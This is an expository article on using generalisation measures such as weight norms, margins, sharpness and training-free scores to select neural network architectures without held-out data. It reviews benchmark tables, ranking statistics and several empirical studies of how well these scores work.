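# Using generalisation measures to select neural architectures without test data

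## Choosing an architecture without held-out data

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's architecture, which is the number of layers, their widths, the operation each one performs and how they connect. The architecture stays fixed while training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output for a given input. Two architectures trained on the same examples can differ considerably in how many mistakes they make on new ones, and the purpose of a search is to find one that makes few.

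Researchers normally compare candidate architectures using held-out data. They set aside some labelled examples, train each candidate on the rest and count its mistakes on the held-out examples. Examples used to choose the network are called validation data, and those used only to report the chosen network's performance are called test data.

Another approach is to train each candidate on all the available data and judge it by a measure that requires no other examples, such as the size of its weights or how fast it learned. Theorists proposed many such measures while trying to explain why large neural networks generalise, or do well outside their training set. Choosing an architecture instead calls for a measure that ranks the candidates roughly correctly, especially near the top.

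### What a search does and what it costs

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divided NAS into a search space, a search strategy and a method of estimating performance. The search space is the set of architectures the search may return. Designers often build it around a cell, a small graph of operations that the full network repeats many times, so the search only has to design the cell. The space can still be large. In a later survey, White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, put common search spaces at between a few thousand and more than 10^20 architectures. A small space of hand-picked choices is easier to search but excludes designs that nobody had thought of.

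The search strategy determines which candidate to try next. An evolutionary strategy, for example, keeps a population of architectures, makes small changes to the better ones, trains the changed versions and repeats. The choice of strategy seems to matter less than one might expect. In one comparison that Elsken and colleagues describe, random search reached about 4% test error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against roughly 3.5% for evolution and for reinforcement learning.

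Estimating performance is where the money goes. White and colleagues write the search as two nested problems:

minimise L_val(w*(a), a) over all a in A, where w*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a)

Here A is the search space, a is one architecture and w are its weights. L_train and L_val are its loss, a graded measure of error, on the training and validation data. Solving the inner problem means fully training a network, so solving the outer problem by brute force requires fully training every candidate.

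The search that made the field popular, by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le in 2017, used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for three to four weeks, or about 20,000 GPU-days. Searches have since become much cheaper, but GPU time is still the main expense. According to *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025), an evolutionary search over 1,000 candidates can take 700 GPU-days. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a large language model design both the networks and the search space for 17 different tasks. Of the $988 they spent, $768 went on renting GPUs and $220 on the language model, even though they had limited training during the search. Each candidate trained for only 30% of its intended epochs (passes through the training data) and for at most an hour, and more than a third of the successful runs used nearly the whole hour.

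### Tables of trained networks

The amount of computation required also hinders research on NAS, because judging whether a method picks good architectures requires knowing how good the others were. Tabular benchmarks address this problem. One group trains every architecture in a small search space and publishes the results for others to look up. To test a score, a researcher computes it for the architectures in the table and compares the resulting ranking with the ranking by recorded test accuracy. So even if a score needs no held-out data, any confidence in it depends on held-out data from problems that have already been studied.

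| Benchmark | What varies | Architectures | Datasets | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | Operations and connections in a cell | About 423,000 | CIFAR-10 | 108 epochs |
| NAS-Bench-201, also the topology space of NATS-Bench | Operation on each connection in a cell | 15,625 (about 6,500 distinct) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-16-120 | 200 epochs |
| Size space of NATS-Bench | Width of five layers | 32,768 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-16-120 | 90 epochs |

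*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) was the first of these tables. Its cells have at most seven nodes and nine connections, with a choice of three operations at each inner node. The researchers trained every architecture three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs. This produced about five million trained networks and took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. For each run, the table lists the training, validation and test accuracy, the training time and the number of weights. It does not include the weights' values, so a researcher who wants to measure how large they grew has to train the network again.

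Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, used a smaller cell but recorded more detail about each network. The cell has four nodes and six connections, with five possible operations on each connection. This gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells, although many of them amount to the same network. The datasets are CIFAR-10, with ten classes of image, CIFAR-100, with a hundred, and ImageNet-16-120, which has 120 classes from ImageNet with the images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Dong and Yang recorded loss and accuracy after every epoch and released the trained weights, which makes their table far more useful for scores that depend on training curves or weights. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that one of these networks takes about 0.7 GPU-hours to train on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on ImageNet-16-120. Training all 15,625 once on each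 dataset would therefore take a single GPU nearly eleven years.

*NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) kept the same 15,625 cells as a topology space and added a size space. All networks in the size space use the same cell and differ only in the widths of five layers, with eight options for each (8^5 = 32,768 networks). Dong and colleagues observed that larger networks in the size space tend to be more accurate, so a score that does little more than count weights will appear to work well there. In the topology space, a score must also distinguish between networks that have the same number of weights but different wiring.

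These tables cover only convolutional networks (which slide small filters across an image) that classify small pictures. Every architecture in a space also trains with the same learning rate and other settings, which Dong and Yang concede may put some of them at a disadvantage.

### Saving data and saving computation

A score that needs no held-out examples could save data in an architecture search, because every example can be used for training. It could also save computation, if it can be calculated before a candidate has finished training. People who promote such scores do not always say which benefit they mean.

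Dong and Yang's tables give some idea of how much accuracy a network gains from training on data that would otherwise be held out. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 25,000 of the 50,000 training images as validation data. A version of ResNet, a well-known hand-designed network, classified 90.83% of the validation images correctly after training on the other half. After training on all 50,000 images, it classified 93.97% of the test images correctly, so its error rate fell by about a third. The difference between the validation and test images probably explains little of this drop, because on CIFAR-100 the same trained ResNet classified 70.42% of the validation images and 70.86% of the test images correctly.

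A score deserves credit for only part of that improvement, because the user of a search that holds out data can retrain the chosen architecture on all the data, including the validation images. Dong and colleagues describe this as a normal last step. Holding out data still has a smaller disadvantage, which is that the search ranks its candidates by how they do with half the data, and the best architecture for 25,000 images may not be the best for 50,000. Where labelled examples are scarce, the held-out set will also be small, so its accuracy estimates will be noisy.

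When data is plentiful, held-out examples are very hard to improve on. Ying and colleagues used 10,000 validation images and found a correlation of 0.999 between validation and test accuracy across fully trained networks. They concluded that even a strong search method was unlikely to overfit to the validation set. But when Jeong and colleagues searched for an architecture on a task called Language, the validation error of their best candidate fell from 9.98% to 5.98%, while the first architecture they had tried still had the lowest test error.

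Several popular ways to reduce the computation needed for architecture search still require held-out data in their usual form. *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (Ru, Schut and colleagues, 2020) reviews the main ones. A search can stop training early and compare architectures by their validation accuracy so far, though this ranking may be a poor guide to the final one. It can extrapolate the validation curve, but fitting the extrapolation model may first require about a hundred fully trained architectures. Or it can train one large network that contains all the candidates and evaluate each candidate using the shared weights, which is fast but often ranks them badly.

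A score that requires a fully trained network frees the validation set for training, but the compute needed for training stays the same or increases. In the CIFAR-10 case above, returning the withheld half to the training set doubles the number of images in each epoch. A search that picks the candidate with the smallest weight norm after full training therefore takes at least as much compute as one that picks the candidate with the best validation accuracy.

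### The generalisation gap and the test error

Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source, which in practice means the examples in a test set. The generalisation gap is the difference:

generalisation gap = test error − training error

Most of the theory behind the scores concerns the gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines a complexity measure as a quantity that should be lower when the gap is smaller. It may depend on the trained network, the training procedure and the training data, but not on a validation set. Below, "complexity score" means any such number meant to rank networks by how well they generalise, whether it was designed to predict the gap or the test error. Someone choosing an architecture cares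 about the test error, and a score that predicts the gap very well can predict the test error very badly, or the reverse.

Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking of architectures by score matches their ranking by the target. Each pair of architectures counts +1 if the score and the target put it in the same order and −1 if they put it in opposite orders, and tau is the average over all pairs. It ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical, and is about 0 for unrelated rankings. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means that the score orders 80% of pairs correctly.

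Spearman's rho has the same range and works with positions in the ranking instead of pairs. If d is the difference between an architecture's two positions and n is the number of architectures, then without ties

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Neither statistic depends on the actual values of the score. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) uses Spearman's rho for this reason, since a score only has to put competing networks in order. Even a very good score is unlikely to reach a perfect 1, because training is partly random. When Dong and colleagues ranked the top fifth of their topology space by one training run per architecture, and again by the average of several runs, the two rankings agreed with a tau of only 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the dataset.

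Now take four architectures, with all errors in percent, and a score that ranks their gaps perfectly.

| Architecture | Training error | Gap | Test error | Position by gap | Position by test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 12 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 4 |

Of the six pairs, the score orders only A and B correctly, placing A, which has the lower test error, ahead of B. It orders the other five (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D, C and D) incorrectly. Tau between the score and the test error is therefore (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. The differences in position are 2, 2, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 18, and rho is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. The same score has a tau and a rho of 1 with the generalisation gap. A search using this score would pick D, whose test error is more than twice that of A.

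D has a small gap because it never learned its training examples properly, so it does about as badly on them as on new ones. In the extreme case, a network that guesses at random has a gap near zero but is useless. If the score estimated the gap in percentage points, adding the training error would repair the ranking. Most scores aren't estimates of this kind, so there is no natural way to add, for example, a weight norm of 40 to a training error of 5%.

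Ranking candidates by generalisation gap gives the same order as ranking them by test error when they all fit the training data equally well, because each candidate's test error then exceeds its gap by the same amount. NAS-Bench-101 comes close to this, since most of its architectures reach 100% training accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also came close, by training each network until its training loss fell to a fixed threshold, however long that took. Ordinary searches instead train every candidate for the same number of epochs and accept whatever training error results. A score that predicted the gap well for networks trained to a fixed loss may therefore predict test error poorly in an ordinary search.

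Real networks show the same conflict. Jaegerman and colleagues trained 6,720 networks that shared a basic design but differed in width, training settings and image dataset. One of their scores was effective rank, which measures how evenly a layer's weight matrix spreads its output over different directions. Among the networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the Adam algorithm, a higher effective rank went with a larger gap, but also with higher test accuracy, up to a plateau. Choosing a low effective rank to get a small gap would therefore have tended to select less accurate networks.

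### Scores after, during and before training

How much data and training time a score can save depends mostly on when it can be computed. Weight norms and margins (how far the output for the correct class exceeds the highest output for any other) normally require the finished network. So do sharpness (how much the training loss rises under small changes to the weights) and PAC-Bayes bounds (upper limits on error from statistical learning theory). These scores have the closest ties to the theory of the generalisation gap, but computing them at the end of training saves held-out data and no training time. Some may be usable sooner. In the 70-epoch runs of Jaegerman and colleagues, the scores' correlation with test accuracy levelled off after about 10 epochs, although their correlation with the gap took about 40 epochs to do so.

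Other scores are computed from the course of training. Ru and colleagues add up a network's training losses over the epochs completed so far, reasoning that networks which learn faster tend to generalise better. They use the sum to predict final test accuracy, not the generalisation gap. Such a score needs no validation data, and it saves computation by letting a search drop poor candidates early. In their main comparison of methods, they allowed at most half of the full training time. When there is enough computing power to train candidates properly, they call validation accuracy the gold standard and do not offer the sum as a substitute.

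The fastest scores are computed before training, when the network's weights are still at their random starting values. White and colleagues say that scoring one architecture this way often takes less than five seconds. Most of these training-free scores use a single small batch of examples, and some use only the starting weights or the number of weights. The number of weights is the baseline for all the other scores because it takes almost no computation and does surprisingly well.

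Newer methods mix the stages, which makes it harder to tell what they save. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first rank a whole search space by combining up to five training-free scores. They then train a sample of about 6% of the architectures for a few epochs and use the results to correct the ranking, with roughly 1% of the compute needed for full training. They call the method label-free because it never learns from the final accuracy of a fully trained network. However, the correction uses early validation curves, so the complete method still requires some held-out data.

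## How a score's predictive power is measured

Kendall's tau between a score and the generalisation gap depends heavily on the networks being compared. If one feature of the networks strongly affects the gap, a score that tracks only that feature can have a fairly high tau.

Jiang and colleagues imagined a score that ranks networks perfectly by depth (the number of layers) but orders networks of equal depth at random. This score would have had a tau of 0.362, because the deeper networks they had trained generally had smaller gaps. Their networks came in three depths, so about two thirds of all pairs differed in depth, and the score must have put roughly 77% of those pairs in the right order. A researcher could have learned just as much by counting layers. When Jiang and colleagues compared networks that differed in one setting at a time, and averaged over the settings, the same score had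 a tau of only 0.11.

### 2,187 networks trained to the same loss

For these controlled comparisons, Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training. They chose three values for each and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, or 3^7 = 2,187 networks.

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of blocks, each with three convolutional layers | 2, 4, 8 |
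| Width | Channels in each layer | 192, 384, 768 |
| Batch size | Training examples used for each weight update | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout | Share of outputs set to zero at random during training | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Optimiser | Rule for updating the weights | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Learning rate | Size of each update | Three per optimiser, such as 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01 for SGD |
| Weight decay | How strongly training pulls weights towards zero | Three per optimiser, starting at 0 |

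They ran the whole experiment five times, with very similar results, and once more on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. In all, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise, reached 0.01. At that level the network typically gives the correct class of a training image a probability of about 99%. They discarded the few networks that never reached that level. If they had trained every network for the same number of epochs, the networks that learned faster would have fitted the training data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted the gap quite well. Any score that merely reflected the training loss would then have looked good. They chose the loss over the training error because the error is noisier and can't be used to distinguish between networks once it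 reaches zero.

Even under this rule, the final training losses varied a little around 0.01, because repeatedly computing the loss on the full training set took too much computation and they estimated it from 100 random batches instead. This variation was enough to give the training loss a tau of 0.149 with the gap. They also avoided data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), because augmented networks generalise better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01. If some networks had used augmentation, a score could have done well just by reflecting which ones did.

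### Changing one setting at a time

To see how well a score handles depth, take three networks that differ in depth and agree on the other six hyperparameters, and compute tau between score and gap within this group. There are 3^6 = 729 such groups. The average over all of them is ψ for depth, and the other hyperparameters work the same way:

ψ_i = (1/729) × (sum of tau over the groups in which only hyperparameter i varies)

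Ψ = (ψ_1 + ψ_2 + … + ψ_7) / 7

A group of three has only three pairs, so without ties its tau must be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. A single group therefore gives only a rough estimate, but the average over hundreds of groups is fairly precise. The depth-only score did so badly because its average tau is at most 1 for depth and should be about 0 for each of the other six hyperparameters. Its expected Ψ, the mean of these seven values, therefore cannot exceed 1/7, or about 0.14.

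To show what counts as a good value of tau or Ψ, Jiang and colleagues computed both for a noisy oracle, a score equal to each network's true gap plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, so it is typically about two percentage points of error. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the results for the rule of thumb that deeper and wider networks have smaller gaps.

| Ranking by | ψ for depth | ψ for width | Overall tau | Ψ |
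|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap with noise of 0.02 | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| True gap with noise of 0.05 | 0.384 | 0.204 | 0.438 | 0.256 |
| Rule that larger is better | 0.909 | 0.171 | – | – |

The oracle's Ψ is well below its overall tau because networks that differ in one setting tend to have similar gaps, so a little noise can reverse their order. A Ψ of 0.5 is therefore much better than it may seem. Of the more than 40 scores in the study, the best was a form of sharpness with a Ψ of 0.516, slightly above that of the oracle with noise of 0.02.

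Only two of the seven hyperparameters, depth and width, are architectural. The other five are training settings, which an architecture search normally keeps the same for all candidates, yet they supply five of the seven values averaged in Ψ. A score with a positive Ψ can therefore still be harmful in a search. The Fisher-Rao norm, for example, had a Ψ of 0.154 but a ψ of −0.553 for depth, so a search that used it to choose a depth would usually have chosen badly. The separate values for depth and width are more useful for architecture search than the average, but they don't measure how well a score ranks different operations or connections, because Jiang and colleagues built all their networks from the same block.

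The rule of thumb ordered about 95% of pairs correctly when only depth varied, but only 59% when only width varied. Width was the harder setting because doubling it changed the networks' gaps so little, or so inconsistently, that even the oracle with noise of 0.02 could not rank them reliably.

### Separating a score from the settings behind it

A score and the gap may be correlated for two reasons. Changing a hyperparameter might alter the property that the score measures, which might in turn affect the gap. Or the hyperparameter might affect both separately, in which case lowering the score by some other means would not reduce the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases using conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing which of two networks has the higher score helps predict which has the larger gap, when some of their hyperparameters are already known.

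For a pair of networks, let V_μ be +1 if the first has the higher score and −1 if the second does. Define V_g in the same way for the gap. Let S be a set of hyperparameters and u their values in the two networks. Then

I(V_μ, V_g | S) = Σ_u p(u) Σ p(V_μ, V_g | u) × log [ p(V_μ, V_g | u) / ( p(V_μ | u) p(V_g | u) ) ]

where the inner sum runs over the four combinations of V_μ and V_g. The probabilities come from counting. For each u, a researcher sorts the pairs of networks into a two-by-two table according to which network has the higher score and which has the larger gap. If the two orders are independent, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and the table adds nothing to the sum.

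Dividing by H(V_g | S), the uncertainty about the order by gap when the hyperparameters in S are known, gives a number between 0 and 1. The final result for a score μ is the smallest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters:

K(μ) = min over S with |S| ≤ 2 of I(V_μ, V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

A score with a high K remains informative whichever one or two hyperparameters are known. The number of weights has a K of exactly 0, because in these networks it depends only on depth and width. The oracle had a K of 0.164 with noise of 0.02 and 0.050 with noise of 0.05, and hardly any real score exceeded 0.050. However, K does not measure direction, so a score that ordered every pair backwards would have the same K as a perfect one. Some scores based on spectral norms had a fairly high K although their tau was strongly negative.

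K is weak evidence of a causal link between a score and the generalisation gap. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that when only two hyperparameters are fixed, the others can still influence both. Fixing all of them would not help, because nothing would be left to vary and K would be zero for every score.

For architecture search, a score only has to predict good generalisation, not cause it. If depth drives both the score and the gap, the score will still be useful for choosing between networks of different depths, but the user could have looked at depth directly. K is therefore best seen as a check on whether a score adds anything to what the user already knows about each candidate.

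### The worst case and the average

Dziugaite and colleagues objected more broadly that the averaging in Ψ hides failures. They trained networks similar to those of Jiang and colleagues with every combination of five learning rates, five depths (2 to 6 blocks), five widths (200 to 400 channels), four training-set sizes and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained each of the 1,000 combinations ten times from different random starting points. They stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.01, when training error was practically zero, so predicting the gap amounted to predicting test error.

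Their basic unit is an environment, meaning two combinations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3 with all else equal. Ten runs of each give 100 pairs of runs. If G and G′ are the gaps of the two networks in a pair and C and C′ are their scores, then

sign-error = ½ × average of [1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)]

robust sign-error = the largest sign-error in any environment

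The function sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. A sign-error of 0 means the score ordered every pair correctly, 1 means it ordered every pair incorrectly, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. An average sign-error is the same kind of summary as Ψ, and (1 − Ψ)/2 converts Ψ to the sign-error scale.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 scores on over 1.6 million pairs of runs. None had a robust sign-error below 0.5. Each score had at least one environment in which it ordered all the pairs incorrectly.

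None of the 24 scores reliably predicted the effect of changing width, and their robust sign-errors were close to 1. A test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of a network's true error, so Dziugaite and colleagues ignored pairs of networks whose gaps differed by less than about two percentage points. Of the 4,000 environments in which width varied, only 328 (8.2%) had enough pairs left. In the rest, choosing the wrong width would usually have made a difference of less than two points. That may be acceptable early in a search, but the best candidates often differ by much less.

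When depth varied, every score had a robust sign-error of 1, and many were wrong in most environments. On CIFAR-10, none did much better than chance even on average, although several had done well on depth in the study by Jiang and colleagues. This may be partly because Jiang and colleagues doubled the depth at each step, while Dziugaite and colleagues often added a single block. The two groups also used different training settings, and most of Jiang and colleagues' networks had dropout, while none of Dziugaite and colleagues' did. One score based on flatness did well when the depth went from 3 blocks to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and nearly all of its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network, ordered all the depth comparisons correctly.

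The scores did contain some information. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues used each score in a linear formula to predict the size of the gap, with the formula chosen to minimise the largest error over the 1,000 combinations. Many scores did better than predicting the same gap for every network. They also tried a milder version of the worst case, fixing only the two values under comparison (a depth of 2 and a depth of 3, say) and averaging over everything else. Some scores then had a largest sign-error well below 1.

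Dziugaite and colleagues prefer the worst case because they want a theory that explains generalisation, and they judge a theory by its weakest part. Someone running a search only needs to find a good architecture. Putting a few pairs in the wrong order does little harm if the score still leads to one, so averaging over pairs of architectures makes sense.

Averaging over datasets and training settings is harder to defend. The user has one dataset and one set of training settings, and can't check whether the score fails there without held-out data. Retraining the candidates from new random starting points may not expose the failure either, because a sign-error of 1 means the score was wrong for every combination of starting points. A sensible report for architecture search would therefore give the tau over architectures separately for each dataset and set of training settings, and highlight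 the lowest value.

### When pooling reverses a trend

Combining different kinds of networks can reverse the apparent effect of a score. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this in about 150 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

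Suppose three shallow networks have scores of 2, 3 and 4 and accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88%, while three deep ones have scores of 5, 6 and 7 and accuracies of 95%, 94% and 93%. Within each group, a lower score always goes with higher accuracy, so tau is −1. But in all nine pairs of a shallow and a deep network, the deep one has both the higher score and the higher accuracy. Tau for all six networks is therefore (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

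Martin and Mahoney studied two scores that require only the trained weights and no data at all. For a layer with weight matrix W, both start from the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. One score is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over the layers. This is the log spectral norm, and it measures the scale of the weights. The other is a power-law exponent, which measures the shape of the distribution of eigenvalues. In well-trained networks, the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ usually falls off roughly as

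density(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

A researcher fits α for each layer and takes the average. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues relative to the rest. According to the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a smaller α is a sign that training has picked up more of the structure in the data, so networks with smaller α should be more accurate. Traditional learning theory suggests that networks with smaller spectral norms should also be more accurate.

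The competition's SVHN networks came in four groups. The networks in each group had the same number of layers and differed only in training settings such as dropout and weight decay. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and test accuracy, so a negative value means that more accurate networks tended to have smaller scores.

| Group | Layers | Log spectral norm | Power-law exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
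| 6xx | 7 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 9xx | 10 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10xx | 10 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 2xx | 13 | 0.01 | −0.74 |

Within the groups, α behaved as its theory predicts, while the spectral norm either trended in the wrong direction or showed no clear trend. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the four groups, both trends reversed, and more accurate networks tended to have larger α and smaller spectral norms.

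Whether to use the trend within groups or the trend across them depends on the decision, though people often take the trend within groups to be the real one. Someone adjusting dropout for a fixed architecture needs the trend within a group, where a small α was a good sign. Someone choosing the number of layers needs the trend across groups, where preferring a small α would have favoured the wrong networks. Martin and Mahoney accordingly expect scores based on scale to capture large architectural changes better, and scores based on shape to work better for fine adjustments to training.

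The evidence for using the spectral norm to choose an architecture is still weak. The reversal involves only three depths on one dataset. In the competition's other task, which used 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, there was no reversal, and networks with larger spectral norms tended to be more accurate even in the pooled data. A search for the smallest spectral norm would therefore have tended to find better networks in one task and worse ones in the other.

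Martin and Mahoney had earlier proposed a score that multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results over the layers. This score removed the reversal on the SVHN networks, where the average tau within groups was −0.53. On the CIFAR-10 networks the average was 0.11, a very weak relationship with the wrong sign.

Martin and Mahoney add that they would have missed the conflict between the scores if they had relied on one overall figure. An average such as Ψ has the same weakness, because a positive value for depth and a negative one for dropout partly cancel.

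### Fragility audits

In all of these studies, researchers check whether scores differ in the right direction when networks generalise differently. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, proposed also checking whether scores stay roughly the same when generalisation does. They call a score fragile if small changes to training barely affect the test error but greatly change the score or reverse its trend. They want anyone who introduces a new score to test it for fragility.

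The audit keeps the architecture fixed and has three main tests. The first changes a training setting, such as the optimiser or learning rate. In one example, with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained on small pictures of clothing, switching from SGD to Adam at the same learning rate changed the path norm from around 100,000 to around 0.1 on the smallest training sets, with little effect on test error. The second test continues training after the network has classified every training example correctly, when the score should stabilise. The third makes the data harder, for example by mislabelling some images, in which case the score should get worse as the test error does.

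Zhang and Louis also devised a test that changes a network's weights without changing its outputs. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the outputs the same. They proved that training such a network with an exponentially growing learning rate can produce ever larger weights while the network computes the same function at every step as it would under ordinary training. When they tried this on a small network, path norms and several PAC-Bayes scores rose by many orders of magnitude, but the test error hardly changed.

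To compare scores, they defined the conditional measure spread (CMS). For a score C and a tolerance δ,

CMS = median of |log C_r − log C_s| over all pairs of runs r and s whose test errors differ by at most δ

A CMS of 0.69 means that the score typically differs by a factor of two between networks with nearly equal error. Some of this spread comes from random starting points, so the excess CMS takes the spread between runs with different training settings and subtracts the spread between runs that differ only in their starting point. A negative result counts as zero. Zhang and Louis computed both measures for three architectures on two datasets, with error tolerances of one, two and five percentage points. They used seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random starting points.

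These numbers don't measure how well a score ranks networks. Two scores in the audit are based on the product of the layers' norms, and one of them takes a root of this product that depends on the number of layers. For a fixed architecture and training set, the two scores always put networks in the same order, but their CMS values at a tolerance of one point are 0.65 and 46. A high CMS can therefore result just from the scale on which a score is expressed. The number of weights has a CMS of exactly 0 because it cannot change while the architecture stays the same. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that this does not make it a good score, and call stability necessary but not sufficient.

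They also consider the objection that a score should respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers can produce networks that generalise differently. They agree that the score should change when the network's predictions change, but they criticise scores that change a lot when the predictions and the test error stay nearly the same.

The audit never compares architectures, so a fragile score could still rank them well in a search that trains every candidate in the same way. The check on continued training is the most relevant to such a search. In the ResNet-50 example, after the network had fitted all its training data, the path norm kept falling slowly under SGD and kept rising under Adam. Candidates trained for the same number of epochs finish fitting their data at different times, so a score that keeps changing will rank them partly by how long they trained afterwards.

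## Parameter counts, norms and margins

Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed in the 1970s, is a way to choose between models using only the training data. A researcher sorts the candidate models into classes of increasing capacity, meaning the variety of functions that a class contains. A class with more capacity can fit the training examples more closely, but some of what it fits will be coincidence. Learning theory supplies upper limits of the form

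test error ≤ training error + penalty

where the penalty grows with the capacity of the class and shrinks as the number of examples grows. Such a limit holds, with high probability, for all the models in a class at once. The researcher trains the best model in each class and picks the class with the lowest sum. If three classes have training errors of 8%, 4% and 3% and penalties of 2, 3 and 6 percentage points, the sums are 10%, 7% and 9%, so the second class wins.

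Including the training error guards against choosing a network whose gap is small only because it learned very little. But the penalty has to be on the same scale as the error. For neural networks, the proven penalties are usually far too large, often well over 100%, so anyone who uses them has to scale them down by a factor the theory doesn't provide.

### Growing a network with a capacity penalty

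Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2016), in *AdaNet*, turned structural risk minimisation into an architecture search. They measured capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of functions can match random labels. For training inputs x_1, …, x_m and a class H, it is

average over random labels σ of [ max over h in H of (1/m) × Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

where each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A class that can match almost any random labelling has a high complexity.

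AdaNet builds networks for two-class problems in which the output can draw on every layer directly. Let w_k be the weights from layer k to the output, scaled so that the absolute values of all these weights add up to 1. Let R_k be the Rademacher complexity of the functions that a unit in layer k can compute. Cortes and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every such network satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most ρ) + (4/ρ) × Σ_k ‖w_k‖₁ R_k + smaller terms

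for a margin ρ fixed in advance, where ‖w_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w_k. The middle term is a weighted average of the layers' complexities. Deeper layers have higher complexity limits, because each extra layer multiplies the limit by a factor that depends on its permitted weights and on the width of the layer below. But a network pays for a deep layer only to the extent that its output relies on it. Depth otherwise enters the bound only through its logarithm.

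The search minimises a simplified version of this bound:

F = average training loss + Σ_j (λ r_j + β) |w_j|

Here j runs over the units connected to the output, r_j is the complexity of the class that unit j belongs to, and λ and β set the strength of the penalty. In each round, the algorithm trains two small candidate subnetworks, one as deep as the current network and one a layer deeper. Both can take input from existing units. The algorithm adds whichever candidate lowers F more, and stops when neither lowers it. Most runs ended after about 10 rounds.

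Cortes and colleagues tested AdaNet on five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, representing each image with 154 colour and edge features instead of its pixels. They compared it with ordinary networks whose depth and width they chose by grid search or by a Bayesian search with 500 trials.

| Pair | AdaNet accuracy | Grid search | Bayesian search | AdaNet units | Grid units | Bayesian units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
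| Deer, truck | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 990 | 2,048 | 1,050 |
| Deer, horse | 84.3% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 1,475 | 2,048 | 488 |
| Automobile, truck | 84.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 2,000 | 2,048 | 1,595 |
| Cat, dog | 69.2% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 1,825 | 512 | 155 |
| Dog, horse | 83.5% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 1,600 | 2,048 | 1,273 |

AdaNet was 1.5 to 4 points more accurate than the better of the two alternatives. It used a second layer only for cats and dogs, the hardest pair, and that layer had 25 units on average. On four of the five pairs, its networks had more units than those from the Bayesian search. On a much larger problem, predicting clicks on advertisements from 33 million training examples, AdaNet chose a single layer of 512 units and reached 78.46% accuracy. The best ordinary network had four layers of 512 units and reached 78.11%.

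These searches still used held-out data. Cortes and colleagues chose λ, the number of units per layer, the limit on the weights and the learning rate by validation accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments they set β to 0 and allowed λ to be 0, which would have removed the penalty. The theory was therefore used to decide that deeper units should be penalised more, but validation data was used to set the size of the penalty. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of building a network in stages. In one variant, they replaced the theoretical complexity with the standard deviation of the last hidden layer's outputs on the training data. Accuracy on deer and trucks was 93.1%, which is within the variation between folds of the original result, so the exact complexity measure may not have mattered much.

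### The main scores

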